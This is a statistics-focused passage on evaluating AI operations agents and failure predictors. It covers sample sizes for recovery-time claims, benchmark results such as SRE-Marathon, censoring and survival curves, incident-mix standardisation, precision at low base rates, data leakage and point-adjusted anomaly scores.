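By the usual 5% standard, a difference is statistically significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. A real change of exactly that size would pass the test only half the time, because the observed difference is as likely to be below the true one as above it. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the real change must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, since a normally distributed quantity falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean only 20% of the time. The requirement is therefore $|\ln r| = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, and solving for $n$ gives

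$$n \text{ per period} = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{(\ln r)^2}$$

A spreadsheet can calculate $\sigma$ from a list of incidents. If a company publishes only percentiles and its durations are roughly lognormal, one can estimate $\sigma$ by dividing the 95th percentile by the median, taking the natural logarithm and dividing by 1.645. For Company B this gives ln(528/67)/1.645, or about 1.25. The shop's ten incidents have a $\sigma$ of 1.29. At $\sigma = 1.5$, about two thirds of incidents last between 1/4.5 and 4.5 times the median.

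| Real cut in typical duration | Incidents per period, σ = 1.25 | Incidents per period, σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,200 | 3,200 |
| 20% | 490 | 710 |
| 25% | 300 | 430 |
| 50% | 51 | 73 |

Benninghoff got similar results by simulation, running 10,000 trials for each case with incident durations modelled on Company B's. With 100 incidents in each group, the test detected a 10% cut only 9% of the time, a 25% cut 38% of the time and a 50% cut 97% of the time. The detection rate for a 10% cut rose to 76% with 2,000 incidents per group and 96% with 4,000. A company with 100 incidents a year would need 80 years to collect 4,000 before a change and 4,000 after it.

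This seems to conflict with Davidovič's finding that 500 incidents are enough for the geometric mean, probably because the two used different standards of proof. With 500 incidents per group and Company B's spread, a 10% cut in recovery times makes the geometric mean fall in about 91% of comparisons, but the fall is statistically significant in only about 27%. Seeing a fall may be enough for choosing between two products that cost the same, but it is not enough for a published claim, because a useless product would also show a fall half the time.

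At these sample sizes, most organisations could not confirm a small improvement from an operations agent. Google's 10% cut in mean time to mitigate, achieved by showing responders an AI-generated hypothesis, would take about 2,200 incidents in each group to detect if its durations vary as much as Company B's. Google may well have that many, but few other organisations do. The shop, with ten incidents a quarter, would need 15 months of data before buying an agent and 15 months after it to detect even a halving of its recovery time. AWS's 77% improvement at WGU would be easy to detect if it were typical, but it comes from a single incident, so the spread is unknown.

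Small studies also exaggerate the improvements they detect. With 100 incidents per group and $\sigma = 1.25$, only a fall of about 29% or more is significant. If an agent cuts durations by 10%, any study of this size that finds a significant improvement must overstate it about threefold. In the first ten of Benninghoff's simulated comparisons of a 10% cut, only one was significant, and it showed the geometric mean duration falling by 30%, from 76.2 minutes to 53.3. A vendor could likewise exaggerate a real improvement threefold by running ten trials and publishing only the significant one.

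For this reason, a range is more informative than a single percentage. Suppose a company's geometric mean recovery time falls by 25% between two years with 100 incidents each, again with $\sigma = 1.25$. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 47% cut to a 6% increase. The agent may have cut recovery times by almost half or not at all, so the company should report the interval instead of 25% alone.

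Reducing $\sigma$ lowers the number of incidents needed. FireHydrant suggests looking at smaller subsets, such as incidents in one part of the service, where durations may vary less. But a subset also contains fewer incidents, so it is usually better to keep them all and adjust for their type in a regression. If type accounts for half of the variance in log duration, the number needed falls by half.

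Another way is to pool data from many organisations. Benninghoff says that two groups of 40 organisations could supply 8,000 incidents in a year. This is too optimistic, because incidents at the same company tend to be similar, so 100 from one company provide less information than 100 from different companies. The groups might also differ in other ways if the organisations chose whether to use an agent. It would be better for each organisation to assign incidents to the agent at random. That also avoids comparing different periods, which the formula treats as having the same mix of incidents, all of them repaired.

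### Mean, median, geometric mean or percentile

The geometric mean needs the fewest incidents if durations are lognormal and every incident gets shorter by the same proportion. For a 20% cut, with $\sigma = 1.25$ and the same standard of proof as before, standard large-sample formulas give roughly these numbers:

| Summary | Incidents per period |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 490 |
| Median | 770 |
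| Mean | 1,200 |
| 95th percentile | 2,200 |

The 95th percentile does worst because it depends mostly on the few longest incidents, about five in a year with 100.

But the improvement may not be proportional, because an operations agent might resolve simple failures quickly and be no help with hard ones. Suppose it halves the length of the shop's five shortest incidents and doesn't change the other five. The geometric mean falls by 29% and the median by 21%, but total disruption falls by only 43.5 of 1,000 minutes, about 4%. If a different agent halves only the 585-minute incident, total disruption falls by 29%, while the geometric mean falls by just 7% and the median doesn't change.

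The geometric mean is best for testing whether incidents in general have become shorter, especially when there are only a few hundred. But it is calculated from logarithms, so it can't include incidents recorded as lasting zero minutes, and very short incidents have a large influence on it.

The median is easier to explain to people who do not use logarithms. It also changes little when a few records are badly wrong. If someone forgets to close a ticket and a 150-minute incident is recorded as 15,000 minutes, the shop's median stays at 36.5 minutes while its mean rises from 100 to 1,585.

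High percentiles of recovery time suit organisations that have thousands of incidents and are mainly concerned about long outages. For those with fewer incidents, reading the individual reports on the longest outages makes more sense.

The mean is still the right summary for calculating past disruption, because multiplying it by the number of incidents gives the total. None of the other summaries can do this, and the availability formula requires the mean. If a company had 1,000 minutes of disruption last quarter and 700 this quarter, its disruption really did fall by 300 minutes. But that doesn't prove the company now recovers faster, and next quarter may be different.

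### What the DORA research programme measures now

DORA, a software delivery research programme unrelated to the EU regulation of the same name, helped make MTTR popular. It has surveyed technology workers since 2014, and MTTR was one of its original measures. In 2023 the programme replaced MTTR with "failed deployment recovery time" (Harvey, 2026, *A history of DORA’s software delivery metrics*). *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics* (Harvey) defines this as the time it takes to recover when a newly deployed change fails and needs immediate intervention.

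DORA changed the measure because the old one mixed failures caused by a team's own software changes with those from outside, such as a data centre losing power. The new measure covers only failures caused by the team's changes. Since 2024 DORA has grouped it with deployment frequency and the time a change takes to reach production, as a measure of how fast a team delivers software. Its two measures of instability are the share of deployments that fail and the share that are unplanned and follow an incident.

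The narrower definition makes sense for studying software delivery, but it leaves out much of what an operations agent does. The shop's wrong setting would probably count, since it was a change to production. The AWS outage of October 2025 probably would not count, because it began when two automated programs interfered with each other, and AWS does not mention a failed deployment. An agent could therefore become much better at handling hardware faults and traffic surges without changing the DORA figure.

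Figures from before and after 2023 are not comparable. *DORA metrics* (2026), by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, still uses the old name, "mean time to restore (MTTR)", for one of the DORA metrics. Anyone who sees an MTTR with a DORA label should ask which failures it includes.

Benninghoff thinks DORA can find meaningful patterns in recovery times because its survey has so many respondents, about 3,000 in 2024, probably from hundreds of organisations. That is plausible for broad comparisons. But the survey records recovery times in wide ranges, with cutoffs at an hour, a day, a week, a month, six months and a year. If the shop cut its usual recovery from 43 minutes to 20, its answer would stay the same because both times are under an hour.

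## Counting the failures that were never repaired and the ones that were easy

The sample-size formula assumes that every incident ends in a repair and that the mix of incidents stays the same. Operations agents undermine both assumptions. Engineers rarely abandon an outage, so nearly every incident they handle has a recovery time. An agent can give up, run out of time or pass the case to a person, and an average recovery time for the incidents it resolved leaves out those failures. Agents are also likely to do best on easy incidents, and they can change which incidents a company records.

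### Timing only the successes

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests how operations agents cope with a continuous stream of faults. Each run uses a live copy of one of three demonstration applications, with simulated users. The test software injects about sixty faults over an hour, at a rate that rises fourfold. The faults include defective code, wrong settings and broken network connections. Observation continues for another half hour. On average, about six faults are active at once, with peaks of ten or eleven. The test software removes each fault after four to twelve minutes, whether or not the agent has repaired it.

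Nobody tells the agent when a fault begins. Every two minutes it receives the full history of alerts and has 110 seconds to investigate and act. It can read logs and source code, restart services, undo recent changes, edit settings and deploy patches.

The score gives credit for three stages. For each fault $f$, $a_f$ is 1 if the agent linked at least one of the fault's alerts to the right incident, $b_f$ is 1 if it named the responsible service and the exact part at fault, and $c_f$ is 1 if it repaired the fault before the test software removed it. Otherwise they are 0. With $N$ faults,

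$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{3N}\left(1-\frac{d}{2}\right)\sum_{f} a_f\,\bigl(1 + b_f\,(1 + c_f)\bigr)$$

where $d$ is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, and 0 otherwise. (None did.) Every injected fault stays in $N$, even if its symptoms vanish before anyone measures them. An agent that linked alerts perfectly and did nothing else would score 33.3, so the score is not the share of faults repaired.

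Tian and colleagues compared ten methods and ran the nine that use a language model on both Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Keep-agent, which groups alerts with fixed rules and asks the model for a diagnosis and a repair, got the best score, 41.3, on Kimi K2.5. Runbook, a script with no AI model that looks up each alert in a table and carries out the listed action, came second with 33.5. Keep-agent's highest-scoring run repaired only 1.7% of the faults, and no method repaired more than 2.4%.

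The repair times look much better:

| Method and model | Faults repaired | Median repair time | Degraded requests, compared with no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.3% | 411 s | 86% |
| Keep-agent, GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.7% | 455 s | 85% |
| Codex, Kimi K2.5 | 1.1% | 456 s | 132% |
| Runbook, no model | 2.4% | 560 s | 111% |
| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 0.6% | 709 s | 87% |
| OpsMem, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | none | 77% |

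Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had the fastest median repair time, 411 seconds, but that median covers only about four faults, 2.3% of those in three runs. A vendor could truthfully advertise a median repair time of under seven minutes even though it leaves out the other 170 or so faults. The times are accurate only to the two minutes between an agent's turns, so the difference between 411 and 455 seconds means little.

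The design of the test also keeps the times short, because a slow repair doesn't count. In one run, Claude Code identified the service that a bad software version had broken. It tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the safety rules rejected before restoring the previous version, which was the right repair. The test software removed the fault two minutes later, before the repair had taken effect. The case counts as a failure, so its long duration is left out of the median. If Claude Code had been a little faster, the run would have counted as a slow success and might have made its median worse.

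The last column of the table shows the number of requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds, as a percentage of the number in a run where nobody acted. In 7 of the 19 combinations of method and model, the figure was above 100%, so users had worse service with the agent than without it. The worst was 150.5%, for the RAG method on Kimi K2.5, which located 40% of the faults and repaired none. Nearly half of its actions affected services with no active fault.

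Some of this is noise. Another method, Orbit, never changed anything in the system, but its figures were 92.8% and 98.6%, so a difference of a few points is not evidence of help or harm. The noise may be much larger, since OpsMem reached 124% on Kimi K2.5 although it took only five actions in three runs. I trust the finding that some agents made service worse, but not the exact ranking.

These results probably understate what current agents can do. Tian and colleagues deliberately chose cheap models, with a budget of under $8 a run, and actual costs ranged from $0.09 to $4.45. Nobody seems to have published SRE-Marathon results for newer models. In *Introducing Devin Oncall* (2026), an announcement by the agent's vendor, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 repaired every fault in SREGym-Lite, a simpler test that presents 17 faults in separate episodes.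 If an agent repairs every fault, timing only the successes doesn't distort its measured recovery time. But GPT-6 Astra reached at most 65% on the 20 tasks of *Incident-Arena* (2026), so timing only the successes can still mislead on harder tests.

Repair rates probably depend on the number of faults as well as on the models. ReAct, a basic agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools, repaired 50% of the faults in runs with five faults and 18% in runs with ten, compared with 0.6% in the full test. The shorter runs also left every fault in place until the end, which gave the agent more time for each one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fewer faults from the effect of more time.

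### Charging unfinished repairs the full time limit

A fault still unrepaired when the test stops is a censored case, meaning that its repair time is longer than the test by an unknown amount. The simplest remedy is to record the full time limit as its repair time.

Suppose the online shop tries two agents on the same ten faults, with a limit of 30 minutes per fault. Agent A repairs four of them, in 4, 6, 10 and 12 minutes. Agent B repairs the same four in the same times, and four more in 18, 20, 24 and 26 minutes.

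| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults repaired | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Mean time, repaired faults only | 8 min | 15 min |
| Mean time, unfinished cases charged 30 min | 21.2 min | 18 min |
| Median time, all ten faults | over 30 min | 19 min |

B does at least as well as A on every fault, but measuring recovery time only on the faults each agent repaired makes B look about half as fast as A. Counting each unrepaired fault as taking the full time limit ranks the agents correctly.

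This method counts a fault still open after 30 minutes as if it had ended then, so the result is too low whenever the repair would have taken longer. The result also depends on the limit. With a limit of 12 minutes, the two agents tie at 10.4 minutes, but with a limit of two hours and no further repairs, A averages 75.2 minutes and B 36. A capped mean therefore can't be interpreted without its limit, and two capped means are comparable only if their limits are the same. The median over all faults is less sensitive to the limit. If more than half of the faults were repaired within it, the median stays the same however long the rest are assumed to have taken.

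Applying a cap to SRE-Marathon removes nearly all the differences in speed. If each unrepaired fault counts as 12 minutes and each repair counts as the method's median repair time, Codex on GPT-5.6 Luna averages about 713 seconds and Runbook about 716, while an agent that did nothing would average 720.

In *SREGym*, a benchmark that gives agents one failure scenario at a time, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) count runs that time out as 1,800 seconds. They explain that this makes the mean time reflect failures. But they count all other runs at their actual length, so a wrong repair submitted after five minutes counts as five minutes, the same as a correct one.

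Counting every failure, not only timeouts, as the full 1,800 seconds would make a large difference for Codex. It had the lowest mean time to mitigate, 376 seconds, but failed to repair the problem in 36.3% of those runs. With this rule, the failures alone would bring its mean to 653 seconds. The other agents' means would rise too, so Codex might still be the fastest. But a quick wrong answer shouldn't improve an agent's repair time, and the rule prevents that.

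### Survival curves

A single limit fits badly when cases stop at different times, as they do in SRE-Marathon, where one fault lasts four minutes and another twelve. Charging both of them 12 minutes assumes that the agent would not have repaired the first one in the remaining eight. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a study early, and they use survival curves. For repairs, the curve $S(t)$ is the estimated share of faults still unrepaired at time $t$. The usual estimate, named after the statisticians Kaplan and Meier, is

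$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $t_i$ are the times at which repairs happened, $d_i$ is the number of repairs at that time, and $n_i$ is the number of faults that were still open and under observation just before it. A censored case counts in $n_i$ until it drops out, so it contributes what is known about it and nothing more.

In an example with six faults, an agent repairs three of them, after 4, 6 and 9 minutes. The test software removes the other three after 5, 8 and 12 minutes.

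| Minute | What happens | Faults open just before | Estimated share unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Repair | 6 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 5 | Removal | 5 | 83% |
| 6 | Repair | 4 | 83% × 3/4 = 62.5% |
| 8 | Removal | 3 | 62.5% |
| 9 | Repair | 2 | 62.5% × 1/2 = 31% |
| 12 | Removal | 1 | 31% |

The estimated median repair time is nine minutes, the point at which the curve first falls below 50%. The median of the three successes alone is six minutes. The area under the curve up to a chosen limit gives a capped mean that accounts for the early removals. With a limit of 12 minutes, this mean is 8.5 minutes, compared with 9.2 if each unfinished case is counted as 12 minutes. These estimates are very rough because there are so few faults, and the last drop in the curve depends on only two cases.

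The method assumes that a fault that drops out would have had the same chance of later repair as the faults that stayed. This is reasonable for SRE-Marathon, where faults are removed on a schedule regardless of how the agent is doing, but it is usually wrong in production. If engineers take over when an agent seems stuck, the faults that drop out are the ones it was least likely to repair, and treating them as ordinary censored cases would make the agent look faster than it is. Censoring wrong repairs would have the same effect. If the agent wrongly announces success at minute five, the fault should stay on the curve as unrepaired until the time limit, because the agent has stopped trying.

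A simpler solution for incidents that affect customers is to run the clock until service returns, whoever restores it. If the agent spends 25 minutes on a failure and an engineer then repairs it in 40, the recovery time is 65 minutes. This includes the time the agent wasted, and the only censored cases are the few incidents still open when the reporting period ends. It measures the combined performance of the agent and the engineers, which is what customers experience, but not the performance of the agent alone.

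### When the mix of incidents changes

Even if every incident ends and every duration is correct, an average can change because the incidents are different. In SRE-Marathon, ReAct's score on one application was 20.1, 17.0 or 7.3, depending largely on which random schedule of faults it faced, though one of the three runs also used a different cluster. Researchers can deal with this by giving every method the same schedule, but a company can't choose its incidents, and an operations agent may change which ones get recorded.

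Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year. Eighty are easy and last 10 minutes each, and twenty are hard and last 240. The mean is (80 × 10 + 20 × 240)/100 = 56 minutes. The company then buys software that cuts the easy incidents to one minute and does nothing for the hard ones. What happens to MTTR depends on how the company keeps its register:

| Minutes | Incidents recorded | Mean | Median | Geometric mean | Total |
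|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 100 | 56 | 10 | 18.9 | 5,600 |
| Same incidents recorded | 100 | 48.8 | 1 | 3.0 | 4,880 |
| Software also logs 200 new one-minute events | 300 | 16.9 | 1 | 1.4 | 5,080 |
| Software's own cases leave the register | 20 | 240 | 240 | 240 | 4,800 |

The same software shortens MTTR by 13% or 70%, or makes it more than four times as long, even though the twenty hard incidents last four hours each in every row.

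Both kinds of change are plausible. Software that monitors a system constantly will detect brief dips that no engineer would have recorded, and it can open a ticket for each. But a company that creates an incident record only when it pages someone will have no record of the problems that the software repairs first. Reducto, a customer in Rachleff and colleagues' announcement, could see both effects. Its agent detected a worrying trend across several alerts and opened an incident itself, long before the company's production alerts fired. The agent also often repairs medium-severity problems before paging an engineer. Whether Reducto's MTTR went up or down may depend more on its rules for recording incidents than on the quality of the repairs.

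The median and the geometric mean, which are less sensitive to a few very long incidents, don't solve this problem. When the company records the same incidents as before, the median falls by 90% and the geometric mean by 84%, although total disruption falls by only 13%. The total is steadier, falling by between 9% and 14% in all three cases. Any report of MTTR should therefore include the number of incidents, so that readers can multiply the two to get the total.

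### Comparing like with like

The remedy is to compare recovery times before and after the change separately for each type of incident. The time for easy incidents fell 90%, from 10 minutes to 1, and the time for hard incidents stayed at 240 minutes. The 200 new events have no earlier equivalent, so they belong on a separate line.

If the company needs a single number, it can standardise, as demographers do when they compare death rates in countries with younger and older populations. It calculates the mean for each type and combines them with fixed weights:

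$$\text{standardised mean} = \sum_k w_k m_k$$

Here $m_k$ is the mean duration for type $k$ in the period being measured, and $w_k$ is that type's share of incidents in a reference period. With the first year's shares, the result after the purchase is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 240 = 48.8 minutes. Logging 200 extra events doesn't change it. If the easy cases are no longer in the register, that type has no mean and the calculation fails, which is better than reporting a misleading 240 minutes. The company then has to recover the missing durations from the software's logs.

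The size of the cut depends on the weights. If the company counted the new events as easy incidents and used the second year's mix of 280 easy and 20 hard, the standardised mean would fall from 25.3 minutes to 16.9, a cut of 33% instead of 13%. Neither figure is a mistake, since the 13% applies to last year's mix of incidents and the 33% to this year's. But a company that sees the results first could choose whichever weights give the larger cut, so it should fix them beforehand. It should also publish the figures by type so that readers can apply their own weights.

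The weights given to different problems can also reverse a ranking of agents. In Clark and colleagues' runs without added disturbances, the agent Stratus repaired slightly more problems overall than Claude Code when both used the same model. But on the 13 problems with unfamiliar kinds of failure, Stratus repaired 59% and Claude Code 74%. A company whose failures are mostly of those kinds should prefer Claude Code.

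The incident types must depend on something the agent can't influence, such as which component failed or what share of requests was failing at the first alert. Sorting incidents by whether the agent handled them or escalated them to a person can give misleading results, even though the ticketing system already records this. Suppose the agent handles two incidents in 10 minutes each, and people handle two others in 60 and 240 minutes. The averages are 10 minutes for the agent and 150 for people. After an upgrade, the agent also handles the 60-minute incident and finishes it in 50. Its average rises to 23.3 minutes and the average for people rises to 240. Both averages get worse, although one incident got shorter and none got longer.

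Looking at one type of incident leaves fewer to compare. If the logarithms of the hard incidents' durations have a standard deviation of 1, less than in the company data that Davidovič and Benninghoff used, twenty incidents a year are enough to detect a cut of about 59%, but not one much smaller. The company in the example could soon confirm that its software speeds up easy incidents, but it might need many years of records to find out whether the software helps with the four-hour ones, which cause most of the disruption.

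## Scoring a failure predictor

A failure predictor is supposed to warn of a failure before it happens. An evaluator scores it by matching its warnings with the failures that followed. Whether a warning matches a failure depends on several definitions, which the evaluator should set before looking at any results.

### Which warnings count

The evaluator first has to define a failure. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Data Splitting Decisions*, used records from the storage company Backblaze to predict disk failures. They counted a disk as failing if its number of sector errors rose during the following week. Such a disk may keep working, so a good score doesn't prove that a model can predict which disks will stop working.

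The next choice is the warning window, the period before a failure in which a warning counts. It should close early enough to leave time to act on the warning. Suppose the online shop needs two hours to copy data off a failing disk, and won't replace a disk that has more than seven days left. A warning is then a hit only if the disk fails between two hours and seven days after it.

| What happens | How it counts |
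|---|---|
| One warning, 30 hours before the disk fails | Hit |
| Three warnings for one disk, 30, 20 and 10 hours before it fails | One hit |
| One warning, 10 minutes before the disk fails | Miss |
| One warning, 12 days before the disk fails | False alarm and miss |
| One warning, and the disk keeps working | False alarm |
| No warning, and the disk fails | Miss |

Counting the ten-minute warning as a miss may seem harsh, because the prediction was correct, but the shop would still lose the data.

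*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar procedure for Falcon, a system that predicts failures of GPUs (the processors that run AI models) at ByteDance. The paper defines a failure as a maintenance ticket of one of four types. Falcon repeatedly estimates the chance of a ticket within the next six hours and issues a warning when enough of its recent estimates exceed a threshold. It then issues no more warnings about that GPU for a while. A ticket counts as a hit if at least one warning came in the 48 hours before it, a period that ByteDance's operators chose because they can still act on such a warning.

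These rules affect the score as much as the model does. A remapping failure occurs when a GPU cannot replace a faulty row of memory with a spare. For these failures, warning after a single high estimate raised recall from 42% to 69% but cut precision from 61% to 29%.

The full system had these results on the most recent fifth of the data. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low.

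| Type of failure | Precision | Recall | F1 | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature | 63% | 80% | 0.71 | 23.0 h |
| Remapping failure | 61% | 42% | 0.50 | 22.0 h |
| Too many uncorrected memory errors | 67% | 33% | 0.44 | 17.3 h |
| Unknown power error | 22% | 70% | 0.33 | 35.6 h |

For every failure type, Falcon had a higher F1 score than the four other methods tested. But the percentages are consistent with a test set of only about 57 failures, six of them memory errors. Falcon caught two of those six, so its median lead time of 17.3 hours for memory errors comes from two warnings.

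Sun and colleagues set no minimum lead time, which matters a lot for one competing model. This LSTM, a neural network that processes measurements in sequence, caught 88% of the remapping failures, and its F1 of 0.495 nearly matched Falcon's. But half of its hits came 2.75 hours or less before the ticket. If moving work off a GPU takes three hours, those hits become misses and the LSTM's recall falls to at most 42%.

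A median lead time leaves out missed failures, just as a median repair time for successful repairs only leaves out failed repairs. A predictor that misses all the sudden failures can therefore have a longer median lead time than one that catches some of them at short notice.

### Why rare failures make accuracy useless

Suppose a company has 10,000 disks, and 10 of them fail in a month. Its predictor has 80% recall and a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly warns about 1% of the healthy disks. A table of the four possible outcomes, which statisticians call a confusion matrix, looks like this:

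| | Disk fails | Disk keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 hits | 100 false alarms |
| No warning | 2 misses | 9,890 correct silences |

The predictor classifies 9,898 of 10,000 disks correctly, so its accuracy is 99%. A program that never issues a warning classifies 9,990 correctly, for an accuracy of 99.9%. The predictor's precision is 8/108, or 7%, so engineers who check every warning will find a healthy disk about 13 times out of 14.

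Precision is low because healthy disks outnumber failing ones by 999 to 1, and even a small share of them is a large number. If $b$ is the base rate (the share of disks that fail), $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

To reach 50% precision with the same recall, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.08%. If 1,000 of the 10,000 disks failed each month, the original predictor would have 90% precision.

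Results on real disks are similar. In one of Lyu and colleagues' tests on Backblaze disks, 0.09% of cases were hits, 0.01% were misses and 0.27% were false alarms. The predictor therefore had a recall of 90%, a precision of 25% and an accuracy of 99.7%. Never warning would have been slightly more accurate, at 99.9%.

Researchers often report the AUC instead, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate. It equals the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen failing disk a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The Backblaze models averaged an AUC of 0.99. Because the AUC doesn't depend on how rare failures are, it is useful for comparing models, but it can't be used to estimate how many warnings will be wrong.

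### Choosing a threshold by cost

Most predictors produce a risk score, and someone has to set the threshold at which the system warns. A lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every possible threshold, so a buyer can see how much precision they would lose by increasing recall.

The best point on the curve depends on the costs of checking a disk and of missing a failure. Suppose a check costs $50, a failure without a warning costs $2,000, and checking a disk that is about to fail always prevents that loss. The table gives the monthly cost for the 10,000 disks at three thresholds, with checks at $50 and at $200.

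| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost, $50 checks | Cost, $200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 0 | 0 | – | 0% | 0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| High | 4 | 4 | 50% | 40% | 0.44 | $12,400 | $13,600 |
| Medium | 8 | 100 | 7% | 80% | 0.14 | $9,400 | $25,600 |
| Low | 9 | 500 | 2% | 90% | 0.03 | $27,450 | $103,800 |

The medium threshold is cheapest when each check costs $50, even though 93% of its warnings are wrong, but at $200 per check it costs more than having no predictor. F1 is highest at the high threshold in both cases because it doesn't include costs.

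The general rule is to warn when the chance of failure exceeds the cost of a check divided by the cost of a missed failure, a ratio of 2.5% with $50 checks and 10% with $200 checks. The rule applies to each additional warning. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one adds 100 warnings and four hits, a success rate of 4%, so the move pays for itself only with $50 checks. The rule also requires risk scores that are true probabilities, but many models produce scores that only rank the cases correctly.

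ByteDance changed its threshold for this reason. In Sun and colleagues' offline test, Falcon used the settings with the best F1. In production a warning means moving work to other machines and running stress tests, so the engineers chose the threshold with the highest precision that still met a minimum recall. Over one month on more than 10,000 GPUs, the system issued 50 alerts for remapping failures and engineers confirmed 40, a precision of 80%. ByteDance keeps the total number of these failures confidential, so the recall is unknown. The 40 confirmed alerts could be most of the month's failures or a small part of them. (Moving the work away can also prevent the disruption that would have proved a warning right.)

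### Test data that contain the future

Researchers test a predictor by training it on one part of their records and scoring it on the rest. Many have split the records at random, which can cause data leakage. A model tested on a disk's behaviour in March, for example, may have been trained on the same disk's behaviour in April, even though a model in production has no future data to train on.

Lyu and colleagues measured the effect on Backblaze data from 2015 and on records of 627,000 computing jobs that ran on a Google cluster in 2011. For the Google records, the task was to predict which jobs would fail. They trained models on either a random 70% of the records or the earliest 70%, and tested them on the rest.

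| | Random split | Time-ordered split |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUC, Backblaze disks | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Average AUC, Google jobs | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Recall of the best random forest, Google jobs | 74% | 55% |
| Precision of the best random forest, Google jobs | 54% | 48% |

At an AUC of 0.91, the model ranks a healthy disk above a failing one in 9% of pairs, compared with 1% at an AUC of 0.99.

The lower score could in principle be the misleading one, so Lyu and colleagues also set aside the second half of each dataset as future data. On the disk data, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) scored 0.986 with a random split, then 0.923 on the later data. With a time-ordered split, it scored 0.934, then 0.927 on the later data. The time-ordered split therefore gave a much closer estimate of the later score, though still a slightly high one.

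One cause is that failures change over time. The share of Backblaze disks with new sector errors fell from 0.19% in the first month to 0.02% in the last, and a random split lets the model learn from the whole year. Another is that related records end up in both the training and test data. *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction* (2026) warns that random splits do this with jobs from the same users and applications. Its best model explained only 24% of the variation in the running times of later jobs. *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* (2023) also found that most models for detecting anomalies in software logs scored lower when the data was split by time.

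Readers can check a failure predictor for leakage by asking for its scores on several kinds of data split. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes a model that predicts which lines of a program will soon disappear. It ranked pairs of lines correctly 83% of the time when the researchers split the data by file, about 75% when they split it by the change that added each line, and 72% when they tested on later data. A steady fall like this is a sign of leakage. Time-ordered tests have become easier to find. Falcon's evaluation and *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* (2025), which uses Google, Backblaze and Alibaba records, both train on earlier data and test on later data.

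### Faults that the experimenter injects

Real failures are rare, so researchers who build self-healing software often create their own. In *When web apps heal themselves*, Aribe and Oracion (2026) injected faults such as service crashes and memory leaks into a web application on a single server, running each of 20 scenarios five times. Their system detected the faults with 91.1% precision and 90.4% recall.

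The recall figure might hold for similar faults elsewhere, but the precision figure depends on how much normal operation the test included, which Aribe and Oracion don't report. If half of the events in the test were faults, the reported precision and recall would imply a false-alarm rate of about 9%. In a production system where one event in 1,000 is a fault, the same detector would have a precision of 1%. If the test contained far more normal events than faults, the false-alarm rate was much lower, and the detector's precision in production would be much higher.

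Other experiments use an explicitly chosen base rate. *Autonomous Self-Adaptation in the Cloud* (Al-Na'amneh, Aljawarneh and colleagues, 2025) compared recovery methods on imitation services at several fault rates, including one at which 5% of calls met an injected fault. A rate that high is reasonable for testing repairs, because a repair system needs faults to repair. But any precision measured at that rate would greatly overstate a predictor's precision on a service in which one call in 10,000 fails.

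Injected faults also tend to be ones the designers anticipated. Aribe and Oracion trained their detector on 10,000 log entries from 20 fault scenarios, and acknowledge that it may do worse on unfamiliar faults. A more useful report would give recall for each type of fault and, separately, false alarms per day during several weeks of normal operation. Buyers could then calculate precision for their own base rate of faults.

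### Point adjustment

Many monitoring tools look for anomalies, stretches of unusual measurements that may be an early sign of a failure or the failure itself. Researchers test these detectors on thousands of points in time, each labeled normal or anomalous, and the detector must flag the anomalous ones. Since 2018 many studies have applied a rule called point adjustment before calculating the score. If the detector flags at least one point in an anomalous stretch, every point in that stretch counts as detected. The reasoning is that one alert is enough to make an engineer look.

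The problem is that false alarms still count one point at a time. In a series of 10,000 points with five anomalous stretches of 100 points each, a detector that flags 5% of all points at random will flag, on average, 25 of the 500 anomalous points and 475 of the 9,500 normal ones. Precision and recall are both 5%, so F1 is 0.05, which is appropriately low for random flagging.

With point adjustment, the detector needs to flag only one point in an anomalous stretch to get credit for the whole stretch. The chance of flagging at least one of 100 points is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. About 497 of the 500 anomalous points now count as detected, while the false alarms stay at 475. Precision rises to 51%, recall to 99% and F1 to about 0.68. Flagging 2% of points at random raises F1 to about 0.77. If the 500 anomalous points form a single stretch, flagging 1% of points at random gives an F1 of about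 0.91.

In 2022, Kim, Choi and colleagues showed mathematically in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* that random scores can come close to a perfect F1 when the stretches are long. In the common benchmarks, stretches generally last from 100 to 5,000 points. They also found that, with point adjustment, random scores beat most of the seven published methods they compared. On data from a model water-distribution network, none of these methods had a higher adjusted F1 than random scores.

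Kim and colleagues also found that, without the adjustment, an untrained neural network with random weights had an F1 comparable to those of the published methods. Such a network outputs values close to zero, so its error is roughly the size of the input. Many benchmark anomalies are spikes, which therefore produce large errors. Any new method should at least beat this baseline.
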